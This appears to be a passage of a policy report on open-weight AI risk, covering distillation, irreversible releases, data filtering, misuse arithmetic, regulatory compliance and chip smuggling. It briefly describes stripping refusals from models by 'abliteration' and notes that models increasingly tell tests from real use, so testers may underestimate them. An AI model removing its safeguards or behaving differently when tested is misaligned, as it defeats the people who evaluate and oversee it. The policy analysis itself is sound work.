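Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. Google researchers developed an early form of it in 2015, and companies routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models, as Google does when it distills its fast Gemini Flash models from larger ones. A competitor can distill somebody else's model without breaking into anything. It opens accounts, asks a great many well-chosen questions and adds the answers to its training data.

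The big American developers forbid distilling their models to build a competing product. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of conducting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts* (2026) reports that Anthropic told two senators that Alibaba had conducted 28.8 million exchanges between April and June. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reports that OpenAI wrote to a congressional committee in February that Chinese firms were using third-party services to get round its restrictions and reach its models.

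In September, three US security agencies made similar charges, accusing six companies, including Z.AI, of extracting billions of tokens since 2024 (Defense One, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*, 2026). CyberScoop quotes the agencies describing the campaigns as "the core—not merely a supplement—of their AI development strategy".

Toner was more cautious in April. She saw strong evidence that Chinese companies distil American models, but said that nobody can copy a whole model this way. Distillation lets a developer speed up or skip parts of its own work. She thought it was unlikely to be the only or even the main reason Chinese companies are so close behind, because their researchers are inventive in their own right.

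EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the disclosures don't measure how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI. Billions of tokens are a small part of a frontier model's training data, which run to trillions of words, although well-chosen answers can be more useful than their number suggests. The agencies may know more than they have published. The companies making the accusations compete with the accused, and they face accusations themselves of training on people's work without permission. The Chinese Embassy in Washington has denied earlier accusations, according to TechRadar.

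Blocking distillation would give society much more time if distillation is what keeps open-weight models only a few months behind, but little if it is a modest aid. Distillation is hard to block because measures strict enough to stop it are likely to flag ordinary use and shut out legitimate customers. The American government also does not want to ban the technique. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that the administration accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model but praised legitimate distillation and open weights.

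Anthropic also argues that illicit copies are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. A competitor who collects a model's useful answers to copy it has no need to collect its refusals, so whether the copy refuses anything depends on its developer.

### Why nobody can take back a release

In April 2025, OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. The company went back to an earlier version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released that August. People were downloading it more than 3 million times a month. If testers had found a similar fault in that model, OpenAI could have published a corrected version, but it couldn't have made anyone switch.

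Deleting the file from hosting sites helps a little. Bengio and colleagues consider this a significant barrier to casual users, but a determined person can look for a copy saved or posted elsewhere. Products already built on the model keep its flaws until the firms that make them choose to update. Tse and colleagues add that conditions of use often get lost when people upload modified versions. Researchers are developing hidden marks that would let them trace a copy, or the text it produces, back to the original model, but people can remove those marks with some effort.

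People can also remove an open-weight model's safeguards, as Bengio and colleagues warn. The altered copy can spread as the original did, so most of its users need no special skill. A developer deciding whether to publish a model therefore has to ask how dangerous it would be if it no longer refused harmful requests.

Publishing a model's weights can't be undone, so some developers release their models in stages. Z.AI let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then offered wider access through its own service, and published the weights last. This gives defenders a head start and lets the developer reconsider before the final step.

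### Leaving dangerous material out of the training

Dangerous knowledge is hard to extract from a model that never learned it, so some developers remove hazardous material from the training data instead of relying on the finished model not to reveal it.

The best-known experiment is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by Kyle O'Brien and colleagues. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, removing text relevant to biological weapons from the training data for some of them. When they tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, the models substantially resisted training on up to 300 million tokens of it, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added later could withstand. The filtered models did no worse than the unfiltered ones on unrelated subjects. According to Casper and colleagues, the filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power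 used for training, though it also discarded many harmless documents.

These models were far smaller than the latest open-weight ones, which can have around 3 trillion weights. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models, which may learn more from each example, would need much stricter filtering. Tse and colleagues note that a filtered model can still use dangerous information that a user supplies. Filtering therefore protects better against a novice than against someone who already has the relevant papers.

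Casper and colleagues report that filtering was ineffective in one test on gpt-oss. The evidence they review suggests that filtering can work when it removes a whole scientific field from the training data, but not when it removes a narrow topic or a tendency such as rudeness. They leave open whether it would work for hacking, where the harmful skill is hard to separate from the useful one.

Moonshot has since tried filtering hacking material out of its training data. In October 2026 it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it would publish the weights by 4 November. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that material on hacking had entered the middle and later stages of training, and that the company removed it while keeping general programming. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0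 per cent, against 90.5 per cent for a similar version without these measures, according to The Indian Express. Nobody has independently verified the scores.

If they are right, filtering doubled the share of the test that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. But K3.1 Pro still did better than its predecessor, so a criminal would gain by switching to it. Moonshot says it aims not to publish weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Closed models were far ahead of Kimi K3 in July, so an open-weight model could become much more dangerous and still be consistent with that aim. The two scores don't show how quickly the model would recover the missing skills if somebody trained it on them. O'Brien and colleagues tested this in biology.

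Other methods are less advanced. Tse and colleagues report that attempts to make a finished model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge have tended to hide it rather than delete it. Some researchers are trying to confine chosen abilities to a separate part of the model, so that the developer could leave that part out of the published file. They have managed this only on a small scale.

### Testing the worst case

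A developer can also test what a model could do for a malicious owner before releasing it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss in August 2025. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Eric Wallace and colleagues trained versions of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, then compared them with other models. The altered versions still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company rated below its "High" capability threshold in both fields. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might slightly increase what people could do in biology, but it didn't substantially advance the frontier. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

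This test is more informative than checking whether a model refuses a dangerous request, because it measures what people could do with the file. But the reassuring result applied to one model in the summer of 2025. Open-weight models have improved a great deal since then, and the same test might give a very different result today. The "worst case" was also only the worst that OpenAI's team achieved with the time and techniques it had, whereas people who download a published model can keep working on it for years.

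Tse and colleagues mention two developments that make such testing more necessary and harder. The gap between what a model can do with and without its safeguards grows as models get larger. Models also increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so even a diligent tester may underestimate what they can do.

### The case for publishing anyway

Supporters of open weights can accept most of this. Their best argument is that keeping models closed prevents less harm than it appears to and creates its own dangers.

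Some research into how models work requires direct access to the weights. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek R1 let independent safety researchers study a model near the frontier. Open weights also let outsiders check a developer's claims without depending on the company for access, and they create competition. Without them, a few companies, most of them in two countries, would decide who may use the world's most powerful software and on what terms.

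Withholding weights could also deprive many defenders of a tool while only inconveniencing attackers. A small hospital or a volunteer who maintains an old but widely used program may be unable to afford a frontier service. Moonshot argues that open-weight models help more organisations inspect their own software, including older systems that get little attention. Skilled criminals, meanwhile, can often trick a closed model into helping them.

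Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues turned part of this case into a test in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They argue that an open-weight model should be judged by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what existing technology already makes possible. Showing that the model could help a criminal isn't enough, because a search engine could help him too. To estimate the marginal risk, an analyst specifies the threat, works out how serious it would be without open-weight models, and considers how well existing defences cope. The analyst then looks for evidence of what the model adds, asks how easily society could defend itself against that added risk, and states the remaining uncertainties. When they applied this procedure to earlier studies of misuse, they found the research too incomplete to establish the marginal risk.

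A model that writes fluent fraudulent emails doesn't necessarily make fraud worse, because criminals already send such emails in enormous numbers and mail providers already filter them. An analyst would have to show that more of the model's emails get past the filters, or that more people fall for them.

This is a sensible demand, but it doesn't justify publishing every future model. A model that could do the work of several specialists would have no equivalent among existing tools, and its marginal risk could be very large. The estimate of marginal risk also depends on what the model is compared with. A release may look harmless if a closed model already has the same ability, but only the closed model comes with monitoring.

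Bengio and colleagues also point out that small increases in risk can add up even when each release looks acceptable. Suppose a government permits any release that raises the chance of a successful attack by no more than a tenth over what existing models allow. Each permitted model then becomes part of the baseline for judging the next one. After ten releases, the chance could be about 2.6 times what it was at the start (1.1 to the tenth power), even though every developer followed the rule. Ten releases may not take long, since Z.AI and Moonshot alone released three strong open-weight models between June and August 2026.

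A government could avoid this by measuring every model against the same starting date. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review whether the cumulative trend has changed what they can safely release. They also consider society's defences, so a model might be too dangerous to publish this year but acceptable once hospitals and power companies are better protected.

With a fixed starting date, however, the eleventh developer might have to withhold a model because of risks the first ten had already created, and withholding it would do little good while people could download the earlier models. If Moonshot had not released Kimi K3's weights, anyone who wanted a strong open-weight model for hacking could have used GLM-5.3 about a month later. A limit on total risk therefore works only if it binds every developer that could publish such a model.

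## Why can the law not stop everyone, and how many exceptions does a disaster need?

A speed limit saves lives even though many drivers ignore it, because every driver who slows down makes the road a little safer. But if a million people obey a law against starting a pandemic and one person doesn't, that person may be enough to cause one. Whether law can prevent an AI disaster therefore depends on whom it fails to stop and how likely those people are to succeed.

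### How law prevents harm

Governments use law to prevent harm in four main ways. They punish offenders to discourage others (deterrence), require permission for dangerous activities (licensing), make people pay for the damage they cause (liability), and stop crimes during preparation (interception).

Deterrence works only on people who expect the police to catch them and who would mind the punishment. Criminologists have generally found that the certainty of punishment deters people more than its severity. A 10 per cent chance of one year in prison and a 1 per cent chance of ten years amount to the same average sentence, but the first should deter more. A government that rarely catches hackers therefore gains little by lengthening their sentences.

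Catching people who misuse AI can be difficult. Somebody who runs an open-weight model on his own machine leaves no record with the developer. In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, a set of essays by American and Chinese participants in a dialogue on AI and security, Qi Haotian writes that misuse is dangerous partly because attacks are hard to trace, especially in hacking. Kyle Chan adds that an attacker could make an attack on one country look like it came from another. Even if investigators identify the culprit, he may live in a country that won't extradite him. The threat of punishment also doesn't deter suicide attackers or anyone else in Bostrom's apocalyptic residual.

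Licensing doesn't rely on fear of later punishment, but inspectors have to be able to see the activity, as they can with an airline's planes. Michael O'Hanlon, also writing for Brookings, expects AI and microbiology to be harder to regulate than nuclear technology because computers and biological laboratories lack a large, distinctive physical footprint. A licensing scheme could therefore cover frontier training centres, but it could hardly cover everyone who runs a downloaded model.

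Liability gives people less reason to be careful when they can't pay for all the damage they might cause. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses this effect. Suppose a firm with $1 million in assets runs an AI system that has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $1 billion of damage. The average damage is $1 million a year, so a $50,000 safety measure that removed the risk would save society far more than it cost. But the firm can't lose more than the $1 million it owns, so its own average loss is only $1,000 a year, and it saves money by skipping the safety measure. A larger company can get the same result by putting its riskiest work into a subsidiary that owns almost nothing.

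Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, distinguish offenders who can't pay for the damage they cause from the "disappearing defendant", whom nobody catches. If courts catch only one offender in ten, they can in principle make up for the other nine by charging that one ten times the damage. But a higher charge makes no difference to someone who already couldn't pay for the damage itself.

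Governments can require people to hold a minimum amount of assets or buy liability insurance before they start a risky activity. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) found that compulsory insurance tends to encourage care when the insurer can observe how careful its customers are, and to weaken the incentive when it can't. Such requirements can also shut out people who have little money but would have behaved responsibly. An insurer could inspect a company that offers an AI service to the public, but not a man running a model in his bedroom, and someone planning a massacre wouldn't comply with a requirement to buy insurance.

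The remaining option is to stop attackers before they act. According to The Cipher Brief's *25 Years After 9/11, the Next Global Shock Could be Worse*, a chemical or biological attack is so complex that security services should notice the planning, but no agency can watch every disgruntled loner. If AI lets one person do the work of a team, security services have fewer conversations to overhear and no accomplices to recruit as informers. AI also helps security services, for example by flagging unusual travel or purchases of suspicious materials, so it isn't obvious whether they or the attackers gain more.

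### People who mean no harm

The law can reach careless people much more easily. A company that deploys an AI system without enough testing usually has an address, a bank account and managers who don't want to go to prison.

Some careless people don't know they are creating a risk, such as a firm that weakens a model's safety training by fine-tuning it on harmless data. A penalty can't deter people from something they don't realise they're doing. A warning on the download page would help more, and so would a rule that businesses must retest a model after changing it.

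Other people know about the risk and gain from ignoring it. A start-up that skips a month of testing reaches its customers a month earlier, and if something goes badly wrong, strangers suffer most of the harm. Inspections and fines can weaken that incentive, provided the inspectors come before the accident, because afterwards the firm may be bankrupt and unable to pay.

There are probably far more careless users than murderous ones. But a careless user is less likely to cause a catastrophe on any one occasion, because he isn't trying to. A determined attacker can also learn from a failure and try again.

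### When the most optimistic person decides

Even careful people with good intentions can cause harm if any one of them can act alone. Suppose several developers have each built a model that could help somebody make a biological weapon, and each must decide whether publishing the weights would do more good than harm. Suppose publication would be harmful, but each developer independently has a 10 per cent chance of misjudging this and publishing. With five developers, the chance that at least one publishes is 41 per cent, and with twenty it is 88 per cent.

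Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that when each member of a group can act on personal judgment, the group will act more often than is good for everyone, even if all its members are altruists. They call this the unilateralist's curse. The most optimistic person decides for the rest and is also the most likely to have overestimated the benefits. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compares this with the "winner's curse" at auctions, where the highest bidder may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less. An entry on the EA Forum gives the introduction of rabbits to Australia as an example of the unilateralist's curse.

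The suggested remedy is for people in this position to consult one another, decide as a group or defer to the others' judgment. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support such a rule. Plenty of good things have happened because somebody went ahead without permission. This is a reasonable objection to a general habit of deference, but it is weaker for dangerous weights, because nobody can undo their release.

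Law is well suited to this problem because optimistic developers aren't criminals, and most would presumably obey a rule they disagreed with. But the law fails if even one of them works in a country without that rule.

### The arithmetic of many users

The same calculation applies to people who intend harm. Suppose *N* people have access to a dangerous capability, and each has a chance *p* of causing a disaster in a given year. The chance that a particular person doesn't cause one is 1 − *p*, and the chance that none of them does is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *N* times. The chance of at least one disaster is therefore:

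1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

Say *p*, the chance that any one user causes a disaster in a given year, is one in a million. The chance of a disaster is then about 0.1 per cent a year with a thousand users and 63 per cent with a million. The risk rises because there are more users, even though each is no more dangerous than before.

Now suppose the law cuts each person's risk by 90 per cent, which would be an impressive result. The million users would still create a 9.5 per cent chance of disaster each year, and over ten years the chance would be back to 63 per cent.

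| Risk removed by law | Chance within 1 year | Chance within 10 years | Chance within 100 years | Time until the chance reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 8 months |
| 90% | 9.5% | 63% | Over 99.9% | 7 years |
| 99% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% | 69 years |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% | 690 years |

Imperfect law therefore cannot ensure safety, but it can delay a disaster considerably. A law that removes 90 per cent of the risk postpones the point at which a disaster is as likely as not to have happened from eight months to about seven years. That is long enough to replace a good deal of vulnerable software or build a vaccine factory.

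The chance of a disaster depends on the total risk from all users, however unevenly they contribute to it. If 999,990 of the million users are harmless and the other ten each have a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster, the yearly chance is 65 per cent, almost the same as before. A government that could identify those ten would have no reason to restrict anyone else, but it can't tell them apart from the other users when they download the file.

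### When the assumptions fail

The calculation assumes that people's chances are independent, but they may all depend on the same thing, such as whether a particular technique works. Suppose the technique is useless in nine years out of ten, while in the tenth year each person's chance is one in 100,000. Each person's average chance is still one in a million, but the yearly chance of at least one disaster falls from 63 per cent to 10 per cent. However, the bad year brings an average of ten disasters. Hospitals and emergency services that could cope with one attack might not cope with ten.

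It also assumes that *p* stays the same, but better models could raise it every year. If *p* doubled annually, the risk would return to its original level a little over three years after a law cut it by 90 per cent. Events outside the technology also affect the risk. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) breaks down the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism into the number of attempts, the share that succeed and the damage each success does. It concludes that more wars in which great powers don't fight each other would probably increase the expected harm, most clearly by raising the success rate, though the size of the effect is very uncertain. AI could also make more people want to attack. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Beyond Misuse* argues that the technology's effects on jobs and institutions could create conditions that have historically led to political violence.

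Finally, the calculation leaves out what defenders learn, and this omission matters most because it can reverse the conclusion. Suppose the law removes 90 per cent of the risk at the start, and better defences then halve the remaining risk every year. The chance that a disaster ever happens is 18 per cent. With the same improvement in defences but no law, it is 86 per cent, because most of the danger comes in the first few years, before the defences are ready. So an imperfect law is pointless only if nobody uses the extra time it gives to improve defences.

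### How many people would try?

One in a million was a convenient number for the example, and nobody knows the real figure. Causing a deliberate catastrophe takes both the wish to kill on a large scale and the skill to do it, and few people have either. Suppose a billion people use a capable model, one in a million of them wants to commit mass murder, and one in a thousand of those has the necessary skill. Then one person has both. If the model raises the share with the skill to one in ten, a hundred people have both.

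The record so far is fairly reassuring. In the years after 9/11, American leaders feared far worse, but terrorists experimented only with crude chemical, biological and similar weapons that killed few people, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *History of Hype and the Possibility of a Dystopian Future*. The 2001 anthrax letters, which did much to frighten those leaders, killed five people (CTC Sentinel, 2026). Guns, improvised explosives and vehicles accounted for more than 80 per cent of attacks in the last decade, according to Exame's *Uma faca de três gumes* (2026), a Brazilian report on a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). That study, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, predicts that AI's effect will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary".

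One reason for this record is that terrorists prefer tools that are cheap, accessible, reliable and easy to adapt, as the Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* points out. That preference may not last if a model makes sophisticated weapons easy to build. The same article that describes the earlier hype predicts that terrorists, who are often well educated, will become able to create pathogens with AI and synthetic biology.

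Whether AI can replace the missing skill depends on which skill a group lacks. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes malicious actors by six attributes: technical sophistication, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A model can most directly supply the first two. It may replace some organisation by doing the work of several people, but it can't supply a laboratory. Zhang complains that developers often don't make clear which kind of actor they have in mind when they test a model. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. That is worrying, but such programmes are far fewer than angry individuals and already employ scientists.

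Some armed groups use AI in place of expertise. Antonia Juelich interviewed 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, and reports in *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (2026) that the group has used leading AI systems since 2023 to operate captured weapons, make bombs deadlier and study failed attacks. "Trial and error can kill you," one former commander told her. "AI gives you accuracy." Juelich also says that the Houthis in Yemen used Anthropic's Claude Code, instead of a human engineer, to write guidance software for a rocket.

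These cases show that AI can add to the abilities of an organisation that already has fighters, weapons and territory, but not that it can give a loner the abilities of such an organisation. Interviews can't establish how well Boko Haram would have managed without AI, and Juelich notes that none of the known cases has reached the scale of the mass-casualty attacks that experts fear. There is now evidence that AI raises *p* for some dangerous people, but hardly any about how much it raises the chance of a catastrophe.

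### "Criminals ignore laws anyway"

A terrorist won't obey a law against misusing AI, but he still needs a model, somewhere to run it and whatever materials his plan requires. Most companies that supply these things have something to lose, and they are far fewer than their customers, so inspectors can check them often enough to make punishment fairly certain. A law that binds suppliers can therefore lower a criminal's chance of success even if it doesn't deter him. O'Hanlon's suggestion of screening people who want to use advanced DNA-making tools works this way.

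*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to AI. The paper, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in October, examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might contribute to a first major attack, and ends with nine falsifiable predictions and two imagined scenarios. Stephen Casper summarized their expectations in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026). He expects the attack to involve hacking or biological or chemical weapons, and the attackers to use either an open-weight model or a closed model with poor safeguards. The second expectation is fairly safe because it rules out only well-protected closed models, but it can still help lawmakers decide which models to focus on.

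Casper thinks that "something's eventually going to happen", perhaps within months or a year or two. The paper defines a major attack as one that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A man with a lorry exceeded that death toll in Nice in 2016, when he killed 86 people. A major attack would be dreadful, but it could be nothing like the unstoppable catastrophe that people fear.

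Casper considers a closed model very secure, though not perfectly, if its developer combines all the available safeguards, from filtered training data to restrictions on customers who keep asking about biohazards. Many developers apparently don't combine them all. On 18 November, the US Government Accountability Office reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks when its investigators asked. The British organisation Tech Against Terrorism put hundreds of requests to more than 130 models, and three in five failed its safety test, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. A model failed if it gave one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject or scored below 90 out of 100. The test measured whether a model provided what the tester asked for, which is easier to establish than whether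 anyone could have used it to kill people.

A regulator could use this kind of test. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* argues that it is fairest to judge a model on its safeguards, because developers can test and improve them between releases. A law could require a passing score before release, and a developer would have good reason to comply.

A law could make sites that host AI models remove versions without safeguards, but this would mainly hinder casual users. Tech Against Terrorism found more than 29,000 collections of files on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, that their uploaders advertised as uncensored or free of safeguards. Many users remove safeguards by "abliteration", which means finding the patterns in a model's weights that make it refuse and cancelling them. This is free and can take minutes. Llama 3.1 8B, one of Meta's small models,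 scored 97 on the safety benchmark before abliteration and about 3 afterwards, and every abliterated model failed the test.

However, suppliers can move abroad or lose business to competitors there. Chan warns of "safety arbitrage", in which malicious users look for the least restrictive AI system in the United States or China. He proposes that the two countries agree on common safety guidelines, since their companies develop the vast majority of the best models. Such an agreement would cover most of what those companies release in future, but not the copies that people have already saved.

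## How well are rules on AI obeyed so far?

A government can reach criminals through the companies that supply them only if those companies obey the law. At first sight the record is discouraging. When researchers checked 391 employers for an audit that New York City requires of some of them, they found 18. American prosecutors say that smugglers have sent restricted AI chips worth hundreds of millions of dollars to China. Several leading AI companies have gone back on promises to pause dangerous work. It is tempting to conclude that nobody obeys rules on AI, but "low compliance" can mean any of four things:

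- Somebody breaks a rule that applies to him.
- Somebody is exempt because lawmakers left his activity out of the rule.
- Somebody is outside the jurisdiction of the government that made the rule.
- A rule applies, but nobody enforces it.

These problems have different remedies. Police can arrest a smuggler, but only lawmakers can end an exemption, and reaching a company abroad usually takes an agreement between governments. A rule that nobody enforces needs inspectors. Only widespread breaking of rules that governments do enforce would be evidence that law can't control AI, and there is less of that on record than the figures suggest.

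### New York's law on hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 has been in effect since July 2023, a long time for a law on AI, though it doesn't concern catastrophes. It covers employers in the city that use software to help decide whom to hire or promote. They must have an independent auditor check the software every year for bias by race and sex, publish the results and tell applicants that they use the software.

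For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students at Cornell University searched for these documents in the autumn of 2023 as job applicants would, spending up to 30 minutes per employer. Of the 391 employers, 18 had published an audit and 13 had published a notice to applicants. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had published an audit and 12 had published a notice.

Some of the 95 per cent of employers may not have broken the law, because it applies only if an employer relies on the software's score alone, gives it more weight than anything else, or lets it overrule other factors such as a human's judgment. Two companies can therefore use the same program while only one of them needs an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether it is covered and doesn't have to tell anyone. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the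 law didn't apply to them. One company said it had complied by no longer using such software for jobs in New York, which an outsider could not have distinguished from a violation.

The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has broken the law. They could count the employers that had complied, but they couldn't calculate what share these were of all employers covered by the law.

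Researchers found signs that some employers were hiding bad results. American officials often suspect discrimination when one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of another's. Of 386 such comparisons in the published audits, only nine fell below that line. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market would fail the test, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then decided not to publish it. Publishing a bad result gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue the employer for discrimination, while withholding it risks a fine of up to $1,500 per violation per day, and only if somebody complains.

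DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary of an audit by the New York State Comptroller, reports that 75 per cent of test complaints phoned in to the city's hotline never reached the department responsible. That department had reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible violations in the same documents.

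Local Law 144 therefore mainly shows what employers do when they decide for themselves whether a law applies and the city hardly checks. The department has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, so repeating the students' search in a year or two would better test whether employers obey the law.

### Promises without a police force

In 2023, leading AI companies also made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, which included testing their models for dangerous abilities and protecting unreleased weights from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no questions based on these commitments, using public evidence from each company up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent, and Apple, which had signed a year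 after the first companies, scored lowest with 13 per cent.

The companies did worst on protecting their model weights, averaging 17 per cent. Eleven scored zero, which means only that the researchers found no public evidence. As with New York's employers, that doesn't prove a violation. Most commitments didn't require companies to publish evidence, and a company has good reason not to describe how it guards its most valuable file. Some signatories also don't develop many models. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be specific and include a way for the public to check them.

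Many promises are too vague to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' plans for managing catastrophic risks on 65 criteria. The scores were low, and the plans' wording often made it hard to tell what a company would do in a given situation or whether it had kept its word. This matters more now that lawmakers have begun to include such plans in reporting requirements, because a law that makes a company follow its own plan won't achieve much if almost any behaviour is consistent with the plan.

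The most recent grades come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which seven experts assessed nine companies on evidence up to 3 June. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and Z.AI and Alibaba Cloud a D−. xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI. Its grades measure how close each company comes to what the experts consider good practice, so a bad grade isn't evidence that a company broke a rule. DeepSeek, for example, had published no safety plan to break.

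According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models came close to a dangerous level of ability. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026, version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its plan for handling dangerous capabilities, removed that promise for cases where Anthropic has no significant lead over a competitor.

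The companies rewrote these promises more than they broke them, and could do so because nobody else had the power to enforce them. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have built a durable replacement.

The retreat suggests that voluntary promises are unreliable, but it doesn't show that the same companies would disobey a law. A company that pauses alone loses customers to its rivals, whereas a law could stop them all at once. Anthropic and OpenAI have said they support having the option of a pause if other well-funded companies, including those in China, stop at the same time and everyone can verify it. The Future of Life Institute objects that they haven't said what would start such a pause, what would end it or who would decide. Their support commits them to very little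 until they specify these terms.

### Smuggled chips

The clearest case of rule-breaking is the smuggling of AI chips. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and smugglers have worked hard to evade the restrictions.

In March 2026, prosecutors charged three men linked to Super Micro Computer, an American server maker, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of equipment to China. TechRadar's *The biggest heist of the US-China Chip War* describes the alleged scheme, in which a company in Southeast Asia ordered the servers as if for itself and the conspirators had them repackaged and sent on to China. To deceive inspectors, they set up dummy servers with Super Micro's boxes and labels. They are said to have got more than $510 million worth of servers into China this way. One of the three, contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October,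 according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Super Micro co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw has pleaded not guilty.

Greg Lui, who owns a computer company in California, faces charges of smuggling another $300 million worth of servers. NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China* reports that he allegedly sent them first to Malaysia and Singapore, where buyers didn't need a licence, and gave the manufacturers false papers about the servers' final destination. This gap in the licensing rules made smuggling easier, but sending the servers on to China was still a crime. In September, prosecutors in Taiwan indicted nine people over exports of a newer Nvidia chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*.

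Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have moved, because undetected shipments aren't counted, but the court papers allow a rough estimate. In one purchase, Lui paid about $7.6 million for 27 servers, or about $280,000 each. At that price, $300 million would buy about 1,070 servers, which would hold around 8,500 chips if each server had the usual eight. The $510 million worth of Super Micro servers would contain about 14,500 more. The total of about 23,000 chips is roughly an eighth of a 180,000-chip cluster, and the largest clusters are bigger still. These shipments alone wouldn't let a company match the frontier, but they would be far more than enough to run an already trained model.

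The American government has charged 17 people in six smuggling investigations since President Trump returned to office, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. The investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, shows how long enforcement can take. The Commerce Department noticed suspicious activity in 2024 and inspected the company in June 2025. In November 2026, the government announced a criminal investigation, but no charges. If Megaspeed diverted chips, their new owners may have been using them for two years.

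Even so, the restrictions seem to have had some effect. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), citing Epoch AI's estimates, reports that the largest Chinese training runs have used about 2 × 10^25 calculations. No released Chinese model was thought to have passed 10^26, a threshold American rules have used for the most advanced models. ChinaTalk describes China as still short of computing power compared with the United States, and enough smuggling would have ended that shortage. Chinese open-weight models have nevertheless stayed within months of the frontier, which fits Toner's argument about the limits of chip controls.

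Washington has also loosened the rule. The Wire China's *Chasing the Chip Smugglers* (2026) notes that Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to China, the same day that prosecutors revealed a smuggling case called Operation Gatekeeper. If sales that used to be banned become legal, smuggling may fall even though people are no more law-abiding than before.

### How the law treats published weights

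Most rules that could have covered open-weight models either exempt them or aren't in force, so a developer who publishes weights usually isn't breaking any rule on AI.

| Rule | Treatment of published weights | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Exempt from some duties, unless the model poses a "systemic risk" | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| US export rule of January 2025 | Exempt | Withdrawn in May 2025 |
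| US voluntary safety review | Apparently excluded | Operating in August 2026 |
| China's proposed export controls | Covered above certain thresholds, but not if already public | Still a draft in mid-November 2026 |

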